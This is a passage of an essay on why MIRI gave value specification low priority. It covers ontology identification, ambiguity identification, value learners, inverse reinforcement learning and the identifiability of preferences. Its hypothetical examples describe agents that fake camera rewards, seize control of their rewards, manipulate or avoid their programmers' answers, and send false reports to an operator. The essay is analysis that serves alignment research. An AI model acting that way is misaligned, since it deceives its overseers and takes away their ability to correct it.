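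Bourgon's statement that value learning had been a low priority in 2015 agrees with this. The agenda is better evidence because Soares and Fallenstein ranked the three parts by tractability before the year began, while Bourgon published his statement after it ended.

### Why a problem with no formulation did not attract MIRI

Of the four filters, only tractability gives a strong reason to leave value specification alone. The problem was focused and dangerous to delegate, which should have counted in its favour, and at worst it was a little crowded. The lack of a formulation should also have counted in its favour, because MIRI looked for problems that nobody could solve even in principle.

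In practice, MIRI's researchers found a problem tractable if they could write down a model of part of it and prove whether the model worked. Soares gave an example in June 2015, when someone asked how MIRI could make progress without an advanced AI to experiment on. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had formally defined an agent that would be indifferent to having its goal changed. Fallenstein then found a way in which such an agent gives in to blackmail. Soares thought a proof that an idea doesn't work was about as concrete as feedback could be.

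Logical uncertainty suited this method because much of the necessary mathematics already existed. Logicians had been assigning probabilities to sentences since the 1950s. Soares said in 2016 that MIRI studied uncertainty about logical sentences mainly because a large body of theory for handling them already existed.

Researchers could also write down what a good answer should look like before they had one. For example, if two mathematical claims can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even if nobody knows which is false. A reasoner that has seen many digits of π should consider a distant digit equally likely to be 3 or 5. MIRI had a simple method for each requirement, but the two methods conflicted, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

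So nobody knew how to solve logical uncertainty even in principle, but people could check mathematically whether a proposal met certain requirements. The agenda gives no comparable requirements for human values. Sotala judged his definition of values by eight criteria, but a criterion such as explaining why people act against their higher desires is hard to check by proof.

Low priority and the lack of a formulation are therefore partly the same explanation, since MIRI gave value specification low priority in part because its researchers didn't know how to start on it. They may also have given it low priority because the parts of value learning for which tools existed looked like machine learning, which other people could do, and the rest looked like philosophy. No one at MIRI put it this way, but it fits what they wrote.

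However, MIRI's judgement of what was tractable wasn't very reliable. Soares and Fallenstein thought error tolerance had tractable problems, but MIRI made little progress on it, and in 2016 MIRI made more progress on Vingean reflection than Soares had expected. The agenda is therefore good evidence of why MIRI stayed away from value specification, but weaker evidence that the problem was intractable.

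### Open Philanthropy's review

Besides judging MIRI's progress in its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy asked whether the agenda was worth pursuing at all. The five results it examined were:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on trust between reasoning systems;
- an unfinished paper by Kosoy on optimal predictors, a way to define good approximate answers to hard computations;
- *Inductive Coherence*, on probabilities that respect the logical relations between claims;
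- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning from patterns when the answers may take a very long time to arrive;
- logical induction.

Steinhardt and Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, were two of the four technical advisers. The others were Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. Christiano often collaborated with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic about its work. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

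The low opinion of the results had exceptions. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper thought it was impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done, and Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's value particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

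Although none of the results concerned value specification, the review casts doubt on two of MIRI's reasons for starting with reliable agents. The advisers doubted that the theory was necessary. Some also thought progress on these problems would be difficult, although MIRI preferred them mainly because it considered them tractable.

Before the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* came in, Soares gave a 45% chance that an adviser would rate its importance for AI risk as bad, 35% as "meh" and 20% as good. He agreed afterward that neither this paper nor the one on delays was very compelling alone. MIRI cared about them because their methods conflicted, and logical induction resolved that conflict.

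He traced most of the remaining difference to two disagreements. He thought a very intelligent system would be much harder to align if nobody had a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could more easily change what kind of advanced AI people build first. Neither disagreement is about values, and a review of four papers and a presentation could not have settled them.

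One adviser saw more promise in research like a recent improvement to Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and the new version corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but he thought that the machine learning community was well placed to do it and that MIRI would add more by working on problems it was likely to neglect. He wasn't discussing value learning, but the same reasoning would have discouraged MIRI from working on the parts of it closest to machine learning.

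### Two statements from 2017

Dewey published a longer assessment of reliable agent design in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that some mistakes in the design of an advanced system would be catastrophic. But he saw only a roughly 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and few AI researchers supported the work. Given both concerns, he saw about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they did relatively little other alignment research.

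He was also about 75% confident that other research was more promising than the theory, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. After he accounted for this, his estimate of the chance that the theory would be very helpful fell to about 10%.

Christiano's preferred alternative depends on his earlier argument that a system doesn't need an exact account of what people want, because even a vague one is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. He argued that a system that starts anywhere near the right answer will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and that this will eventually lead it to the right behaviour. If he was right, value learning may be much easier than the agenda implies, and MIRI had less reason to put it off.

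Dewey also noted that other topics MIRI had proposed, including value specification and corrigibility, had strong support from a few prominent researchers, and that Open Philanthropy's advisers had consistently found them more promising than reliable agent design, which MIRI put first. This outside interest made value specification less likely to be neglected. Dewey thought other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect reliable agent design, so he wanted to support at least some work on it. He considered MIRI's size about right for this.

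In reply, Soares compared the mistakes he feared to a choice made by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice seemed small but was still a major source of security holes decades later. He thought a serious flaw could lead to catastrophe, but that more often the system would not work, or its developers would see that it was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

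Taylor also set out the motivations for this research in early 2017, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017). She distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that arises inside one of its parts. In AlphaGo, the program that DeepMind built to play Go, the designers understood the search through possible moves and the training procedure. They didn't understand whatever the trained network did to pick out promising moves. From this she built an argument in five steps:

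1. The first AI systems that can act decisively on the world will be good at planning, which means choosing actions by predicting their consequences.
2. If AI develops in the usual way, the part that the designers understand will not do this planning well.
3. The good planning will therefore happen inside parts that they don't understand.
4. A planner that arises there will have a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.
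5. The usual path therefore leads to catastrophe.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had discussed the argument with Taylor, was most sceptical of the claim about planning. He expected the first such systems to plan only within certain areas, as AlphaGo plans its moves without a model of the physical world. Taylor herself wrote that MIRI's choice of particular topics, such as decision theory, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly. People continued to disagree about what the case for the work was. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collected four separate arguments for it.

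The second step matters most for value specification. Taylor thought that if designers still understand the part of a system that plans, the most important research would be on directing it towards useful objectives, and she listed inverse reinforcement learning among the topics. If they don't, a well-specified goal is of little use, because the planner will have a goal of its own. MIRI strongly expected designers to stop understanding the planner, while Taylor said she was somewhat confused about the details. She also pointed out that research on reliable agents doesn't solve the whole problem, since people have to specify the system's goals at some point either way.

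## Learning values from labelled examples

In the simplest kind of value learning, people label some outcomes as good or bad, and the system generalises from the labels. The system has to match the labels to things in its own model of the world and notice what the labels leave undecided. MIRI's researchers did not know how to program either step fully, even with unlimited computing power.

The diamond example is about finding what a goal refers to. In MIRI's version, the Jupiter-sized computer has internet access and robotic factories and laboratories. Diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four others, and it doesn't matter what the computer takes apart to get the carbon.

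### What AIXI can maximise

The best-known brute-force agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. MIRI used a simplified version of it as an example of a problem with a solution in principle: a reinforcement learner that tests every possible program as a hypothesis about its reward. In AIXI, each program takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then calculates the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of turns ahead and takes the first action of the best sequence.

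The score that AIXI is meant to maximise is

Σ<sub>*M*</sub> 2<sup>−⟨*M*⟩</sup> · *R*<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*),

where *M* is a program, ⟨*M*⟩ is its length in bits, and *R*<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*) is the total reward that an agent *A* collects if *M* is the true world.

To define a diamond maker in the same way, a programmer would replace *R*<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*) with the amount of diamond that exists over time when *A* acts in world *M*, but nobody knows how to calculate this amount. The reward is easy to find because every program prints it as part of its output. The diamond, if it is represented anywhere, is somewhere inside the program, and AIXI runs each program but uses only its output.

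Looking inside would not help without a rule for interpreting the contents. This problem is called *ontology identification*, and an article on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website Arbital gives an extreme example. A program might predict AIXI's observations well by simulating a large universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves and works out the predictions. To find the diamond in AIXI's own world, a programmer would have to find that civilisation in the simulation, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond.

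Another option is to reward AIXI whenever a camera shows diamonds. But AIXI would maximise the reward, and showing the camera a picture may be easier than making diamond. Soares gives a similar example, in which an agent rewarded for smiling faces on a video feed puts a photograph in front of the camera. If people handed out the rewards themselves and punished such tricks, a sufficiently intelligent agent would keep them happy until it could seize control of the rewards. MIRI therefore said that the brute-force method works only if the source of the score is indestructible.

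### When the model changes

A programmer could instead make the hypotheses readable. *Ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of atoms, and they fix how each hypothesis represents those atoms. Every carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

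Scoring outcomes by counting carbon atoms works until the agent discovers nuclear physics. If the agent can change its model, it may adopt one that contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. According to Soares, the counting program could then find no carbon atoms and give every outcome the same score. The agent's choices would depend on the tiny remaining probability that basic carbon atoms are hidden somewhere.

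If the agent can't change its model, it has to explain nuclear physics using only atoms. According to the Arbital article, the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, built from the atoms in the agent's model, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in our universe.

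Ontology identification is the problem of avoiding both results. An ontology here is the set of things that a model contains. People who learn nuclear physics conclude that carbon atoms always consisted of a six-proton nucleus and electrons, and they go on valuing diamonds as before. But when the Arbital article was written, no later than 2016, nobody had even a candidate formula for this step.

The new model also raises the question of whether carbon-14 should count towards the diamond. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as other carbon, but its nuclei have eight neutrons, while most carbon nuclei have six. The programmers' definition can't settle this, because they didn't know about neutrons when they wrote it. The Arbital article compares the question to how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as human brains. If a system redefines "person"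 in terms of brain parts, the new definition will imply an answer about chimpanzees, even if nobody intended it to.

The system could ask its programmers about carbon-14, which would help as long as it can still identify them. If its concept of a programmer also depends on atoms, the same change of model may leave it unable to identify them.

Discoveries in physics are rare, but an agent could also change its model because it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. According to the Arbital article, this would probably happen much earlier than a change caused by new physics.

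### Models with several levels

A realistic agent would not track every atom. It might model an aeroplane in terms of wings to calculate lift, atoms to study the fuel's chemistry, and nuclei for nuclear engineering. Human goals also concern large things such as money or people. Soares and Fallenstein therefore included multi-level world-models among their problems.

People seem to manage this by starting at a middle level of description. They first learn about rocks and other people, then that these consist of atoms, and later that atoms have parts too. They never need to be sure that they have found the most basic level. MIRI could not say what data structure would allow a machine to do the same, and according to the Arbital article, there was no known proposal for reasoning about probability in such a model, even with infinite computing power.

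If people attach labels to objects in the system's model, the labels may stop making sense when the model changes. If they instead label observations, such as video of a healthy patient, the system first has to work out which object in the world the label is about. Soares suggested that the system could infer what people had labelled using the same method it already uses to infer what in the world causes its observations, and do so again whenever it found a better model. He thought this was promising, but that no one could come close to formalising it without new ideas.

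The Arbital article considers restricting the hypotheses to networks of causes and effects. A programmer could then refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond", a phrase with no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. But such a network can simulate another program, and the diamond would again be hidden inside that program.

### De Blanc's translation

Three years before the agenda, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addressed one part of the problem formally. It proposed a way to translate a goal from an old model to a new one. De Blanc wrote it at MIRI, which then had a different name.

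De Blanc considered models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model from one state to another with some probability, and each state produces an observation with some probability. The programmers have given every state of the old model a utility, *U*. De Blanc looked for a function φ that gives the probability that each state of the new model corresponds to each state of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

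To find φ, he also looks for a function in the opposite direction, so that each model can be used to make the other's predictions. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations after translation. De Blanc measures the discrepancies with a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions and chooses the two functions that minimize their sum.

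He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions. The best one matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

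This example is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it depends only on the structure of the two corridors, not on why anyone wanted the agent in the third cell. Carbon-14 raises the same difficulty, since two models can match closely in structure without determining which new things ought to count.

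De Blanc acknowledged that his method was ad hoc, applied only to finite models in which the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and was too slow for large models. In a comment on the paper, Colthurst (2013) objected that the translated utility could jump between neighbouring states when the new model is much finer than the old one. One reply was that the utility need not jump, because φ returns probabilities, which can change gradually.

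A more serious limit for value learning is that the method assumes programmers understand the old model and have given every state in it a utility, which they can't do for human values. De Blanc briefly mentioned an alternative in which programmers give utilities to only some states and the agent generalises to the rest. That would be close to learning from labelled examples, but he left it as an open problem.

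Even so, the paper counts against the claim that nobody could formulate any of this. De Blanc stated a problem precisely, gave a criterion for a good answer and tested a method. He also suggested next steps, such as trying continuous models and larger, more structured ones. Soares discussed ontology identification in about a page of his 2015 report, called de Blanc's work a preliminary examination and left the problem open. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu found little literature on the problem and only superficial discussion. Because so few people had tried to extend de Blanc's method, its limits can't show how hard the problem was.

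Pärnpuu argued that people had been treating several problems as one. Sometimes a new model describes the same things in finer detail, and the old terms reduce neatly to the new ones. Sometimes the same thing can be made in many different ways, or the two models have no common measure. Sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. He expected these problems to need different methods and some to be much easier than others, which would make the lack of a single formula for all of them less discouraging than it sounds.

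A more general definition of translation appears in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which is about how people can supervise AI systems whose behaviour they can't fully evaluate. It defines an ontology as a function λ that describes each possible course of events ξ by a list of numbers, one for each feature. A linear function Ψ translates ontology λ₁ into ontology λ₂ if Ψ(λ₁(ξ)) = λ₂(ξ) for every ξ. For example, if λ₁ lists the amounts of carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14, and λ₂ lists only the total amount of carbon, then Ψ adds the three amounts.

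This defines a correct translation exactly, provided both descriptions already cover every case. It can't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because λ₂ must contain the answer before anyone can check Ψ against it.

### Where MIRI counted this work

Soares and Fallenstein put ontology identification under realistic world-models, in the part of the agenda on reliable agents. They reasoned that measuring how well an agent pursues a goal in the real world requires a way to evaluate a model of the world in terms of that goal. They put multi-level world-models under value specification, although that problem is hard to separate from ontology identification.

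Arbital's *Value identification problem* classifies the work differently, listing ontology identification among the difficulties of telling an AI which outcomes are valuable. By that classification, MIRI's records list some of the work on specifying goals under another heading.

It was not much work, however. Malo Bourgon listed Soares's report on world-models in the category "logical uncertainty and naturalised induction", among the papers based on research from before 2015. Counting it under value specification instead would add one paper for that year but no new research. That category's high score came mostly from logical uncertainty. For the following year, MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) describes two lines of work in the same area, logical induction and Kosoy's theory of approximation, and neither is about finding the objects of a goal.

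Soares said in October 2016 that logical induction was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of his five big problems. One of the five was identifying what goals refer to. He didn't say which problems he meant, but logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter reasoners are the most likely, since MIRI reported results from logical induction on both.

The record gives no reason to think that MIRI would have solved value specification by giving it higher priority. Ontology identification belonged to the part of the agenda that MIRI put first, and it still produced little. However, being in that part did not ensure that anyone worked on it, and Soares thought it had to wait for a better understanding of multi-level models.

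### What the examples leave undecided

Even if the system can reliably find people, machines and facial expressions in its model, it could still learn the wrong values from correct labels. In the agenda's example, people label many observations of happy humans as good and many of needlessly suffering humans as bad, but don't think to include machines that look human.

A simple version has two features: whether a figure is a real human or a machine, and whether it seems to be smiling or suffering. The examples cover only two of the four combinations. Each of the other two could have either label, so four rules fit the examples equally well.

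| Rule | Smiling human | Suffering human | Smiling machine | Suffering machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Labels in the examples* | *good* | *bad* | *none* | *none* |
| Good if the figure smiles | good | bad | good | bad |
| Good only if a real human smiles | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Bad only if a real human suffers | good | bad | good | good |
| Good if a human smiles or a machine suffers | good | bad | bad | good |

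More examples of the same kind would not help, because all four rules would fit those too. The usual test, in which programmers check the system against labelled examples they held back, would not help either. Soares repeats an old parable about a program trained to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on the held-back photographs but failed on new ones. All the tanks had been photographed on a cloudy day and all the empty woods on a sunny one, so the program had learned to recognise brightness.

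A preference for simple rules makes the problem worse. It favors the first rule in the table, which is the simplest because it depends on only one feature, and a powerful system that followed that rule might fill the world with smiling machines.

The agenda's proposed solution is ambiguity identification. The system would ask about an undecided distinction by making up cases that differ from the examples only in that respect. For the examples in the table, this takes two questions, one about smiling machines and one about suffering machines.

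The number of questions grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose the examples differ only in whether a human smiles or suffers, and 30 other yes-or-no features are the same in all of them. The examples then label only two of the 2<sup>31</sup> (about two billion) possible combinations, and a detailed model of the world contains far more than 30 features. The system could ask about one feature at a time, but it would miss features that matter only together. A locked door may be harmless, and so may a fire that everyone can walk away from, but a fire is dangerous to people locked in with it.

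The system therefore has to choose its questions. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind because they already know roughly what people value, which is what the system is trying to learn.

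Choosing a good question takes less knowledge than answering it, so this circularity is less serious than it looks. Soares and Fallenstein thought a system could work out that people care more about whether a figure is human than about whether there is a breeze, without a detailed understanding of human psychology. Soares suggested studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, as Sotala did, or looking for some other compact test of which ambiguities matter, but he didn't have such a test.

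Ambiguity identification was therefore partly formulated. Finding cases on which the surviving rules disagree is a well-defined task, at least for a fixed list of features. It was concrete enough for Taylor to include a version in the 2016 agenda. But the 2014 agenda lacked a formal way to tell an important disagreement from a trivial one.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a value as a function *A*: *E* → ℝ, which gives each entity in a set *E* a number for how well it accords with that value. If *E* contains the four kinds of figure in the table, *A* needs four numbers, but the examples provide information about only two of them. The definition also assumes a given set *E*, so it doesn't specify what a system should do when a new model of the world replaces the entities in that set.

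Asking people can also go wrong when the question changes their minds. Soares considers a system that searches for moral arguments and asks its operators which ones are valid. A very powerful search might find an invalid argument so persuasive that anyone who reads it will call it valid. The operators would then mislabel it and have no way to tell.

Soares thought that a system with a good enough model of people might already have enough information to decide that brains matter more than breezes. It could then avoid asking many of these questions, but its designers would have to make it use that information "in exactly the right way".

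## Inferring values from human behaviour

A system could also learn values by watching what people do, so people wouldn't have to label outcomes. This idea had been expressed as a formula three years before MIRI's agenda, and machine learning researchers had worked on a version of it since about 2000. Every version requires somebody to supply a rule that connects what people do with what they want.

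### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey, who later assessed MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy, proposed the formula in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He objected that a reinforcement learner always aims to earn as much reward as possible, which isn't what people want. He defined an alternative, the value learner, which must learn from evidence what it should maximise.

Let *e* be what the agent has observed so far, *h* a possible complete history of its observations and actions, and *U* a utility function that might be the right one. The agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

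Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *e*, *a*) · Σ<sub>*U*</sub> *P*(*U* | *h*) · *U*(*h*).

The inner sum scores a history under every candidate utility function, weighting each score by the function's probability given that history. The outer sum averages the results over the histories that the action might lead to.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to bring you a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% chance to your being at work, and a sandwich delivered to the right place is worth 1. Flying to your office has an expected score of 0.6, and flying to your home has 0.4. Finding out where you are first raises the expected score to 1, so the drone does that if it can.

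The drone can do this because its programmer has already decided what its observations mean. If you are at work, the right utility function is the one that values a sandwich at work. Dewey's formula does not supply such a rule for human values, because it takes *P*(*U* | *h*) as an input. An agent can test a factual hypothesis by its predictions. For example, rain today becomes less probable as the day stays dry. But the hypothesis that people value freedom above comfort predicts nothing until somebody adds an assumption about how such people would behave. Dewey acknowledged this, writing that his agents could learn any utility function as long as people gave them "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it.

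### Agents that influence what they learn

A value learner's actions affect which evidence it receives, so it may have a reason to avoid some evidence. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people. It thinks there is a 50% chance that only cakes are valuable and a 50% chance that only deaths are. It can ask its programmers which is right before it acts, and it will believe their answer.

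If the agent doesn't ask, it kills three people, because three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to it and one cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths, sure in either case that this is right. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks. But a programmer can easily make the mistake of having the agent judge its future actions by its present values. Each result then counts for half as much, so asking is worth only 1 and the agent doesn't ask.

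Correcting that mistake is not enough. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would prefer to ask, even though the answer would be the same. A more capable agent could also influence the answer. Armstrong suggested that it might choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions, or take over the channel and send the answers itself.

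He proposed a condition that would remove the incentive. For every utility function *u*, action *a* and fact *f*,

E[*P*(*u* is correct | *f*, *a*)] = *P*(*u* is correct | *f*).

In words, no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to a utility function later. Armstrong called this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that can predict the answer "cake" must already believe it, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition has to hold for every fact because of statements such as "the right option is the harder one". Hearing this leaves the agent's overall probabilities at 50–50 but means it must produce one unit instead of three, so an agent without this extra condition would avoid hearing the statement.

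This condition gave researchers a requirement for value learning that they could check by proof, which the 2014 agenda lacked. But it concerns only how an agent learns, so an agent that is certain from the start that deaths are valuable, and never changes its mind, satisfies it. Armstrong also didn't know how to design an agent that met the condition, and he thought it might be too strong to be useful.

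He did construct a simpler agent, whose utility function people can replace. When it changes from *u* to *v*, its new goal is to maximise

*v* − E(*v* | change) + E(*u* | no change),

plus a constant from earlier changes. The two expected values cancel whatever the agent could have gained or lost by the change. Armstrong proved that it pursues *u* fully until then and *v* fully afterward, with no incentive to cause or prevent the change. The design has drawbacks. The agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now, and it may not preserve the machinery that lets people change its goal. It also needs someone to supply *v*. Armstrong wrote that getting an agent to end up with values that are good for people was the "much bigger" part of the challenge.

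### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses reinforcement learning by inferring the reward from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave well in a particular domain. They pointed out that a reward can often be described much more briefly than the behaviour itself. For example, a preference for arriving quickly without hitting anything can explain a great many turns of a steering wheel.

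Ng and Russell assumed that the observed person acted optimally. Many rewards then fit the behaviour, including one that is the same for every action, which makes all behaviour optimal. They therefore chose the reward under which the observed behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

Later methods mostly assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake. This works well if the mistakes are random. But if a smoker tries to quit every morning and fails every afternoon, a system that assumes this will conclude that he wants to smoke. Owain Evans and colleagues developed methods that infer a few specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences, but researchers have to specify which biases to look for.

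### What operator modelling adds

Soares described operator modelling as an approach in which a system marks one part of its world-model as the operator, uses explicit rules to extract preferences from that part, and rates outcomes by those preferences. He considered inverse reinforcement learning one way to do this, but thought existing versions missed part of the problem.

Suppose an operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life better. If the operator trusts the report, the second option gives them better observations. Most people would reject it if they knew what had happened, because they care about the friend and not only about what they hear. A reward that depends on observations alone can't represent their concern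 for what actually happens to the friend.

Soares also expected the system's model of the operator to change. It might at first represent the operator as a simple reward function, and later as a changing thing made of cells, atoms and quantum fields. The rules for extracting preferences would have to work for every version of the model, which is the ontology identification problem again, applied to a person instead of a diamond.

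The system might also make the operator easy to please, which is the danger Sotala tried to prevent. Its designers can't just forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks has some influence.

Soares wrote that this ability "seems critical in the long run, but hard to make immediate research progress upon". He suggested more work on inverse reinforcement learning, or on a system that learns from labelled examples how to extract preferences. His caution fits the agenda, which ranked value specification last for tractability.

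### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, considered whether enough data and computing power would solve these problems. He imagined a system with unlimited computation and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this simplified problem was unsolved and that researchers had made very little headway on it.

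He argued that the system already predicts the person perfectly, so a more accurate model can't help. If the system acts on its predictions, it does exactly what the person would do, mistakes included. Doing better requires identifying which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. A model of human error is therefore "the main affair" and not a refinement to add later.

The usual methods of machine learning don't produce a model that separates people's mistakes from their sensible choices, because they are trained to predict both. Christiano didn't expect a description of how people depart from rationality to be any simpler than a description of all human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't help much either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success. He thought cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but would more likely show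 that the question was badly defined.

Christiano still considered learning goals from behaviour a particularly promising approach to AI safety. A simple model of human error is good enough in a narrow domain such as driving, where people behave almost rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

Researchers call the larger aim *ambitious value learning*. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a system that maximises it can make the world better for them than they could themselves. *Narrow value learning* aims to learn the preferences that matter for a limited task. Much inverse reinforcement learning aims only to imitate people, which doesn't require ambitious value learning. The 2014 agenda needed more than imitation because its example was a machine that finds a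 cure for cancer, which people haven't done.

### Cake or salad

A small calculation shows how much depends on the model of error. Suppose someone who can have cake or salad picks cake 70% of the time. Noisy rationality usually takes the form of a logistic rule:

*P*(cake) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*(*R*<sub>cake</sub> − *R*<sub>salad</sub>)</sup>).

*R* is the reward that the person gets from each food, and *β* measures how rational the person is. At *β* = 0 the choices are random, and as *β* grows the person picks the better food more and more reliably. Setting the probability to 0.7 and solving gives

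*β*(*R*<sub>cake</sub> − *R*<sub>salad</sub>) = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The choices therefore reveal only the product of the person's rationality and the difference in reward. Very different people have the same product.

| Rationality *β* | Reward of cake minus salad | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | Hardly cares, but acts reliably on a slight preference for cake |
| 1 | 0.85 | Prefers cake and sometimes slips |
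| 0.1 | 8.5 | Loves cake, but chooses almost at random |
| −1 | −0.85 | Prefers salad, but tends to pick the worse option |

A helpful machine should treat these people differently. It can serve the first whatever is convenient, but should make sure the third gets cake and bring the fourth salad. Watching ten thousand more meals would not help it decide, because the extra data would only make its estimate of the 70% more precise.

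Observing other choices helps a little. If the same person picks cake over soup 84% of the time, the difference between cake and soup is about twice the difference between cake and salad, whatever *β* is. But this assumes that the person is equally rational about both choices, which is doubtful when a machine has to compare the person's choice of lunch with their choice of pension. The comparison also doesn't show whether *β* is positive or negative, because reversing every preference and the sign of *β* gives the same percentages.

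Most people would reject the last row of the table as an account of lunch because of what they already believe about people, not because of anything in the data. They accept similar accounts in other cases, such as that of a gambler who wants to stop.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that Occam's razor can't exclude the perverse explanation as needlessly complicated. Scientists often use this principle to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, preferring the simpler one.

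Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and it turns a reward into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer who knows π has to find a pair with *p*(*R*) = π. Without further assumptions, any reward fits, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. Whatever a machine then does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest possible.

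Armstrong and Mindermann then measured the complexity of each pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour π whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
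- The person gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few extra lines of program, so it can't be much more complex than π. The correct pair (*p*, *R*) also has a mirror image (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans against those wants. The mirror image takes only two extra minus signs to write, so Occam's razor can barely distinguish what people want from its opposite.

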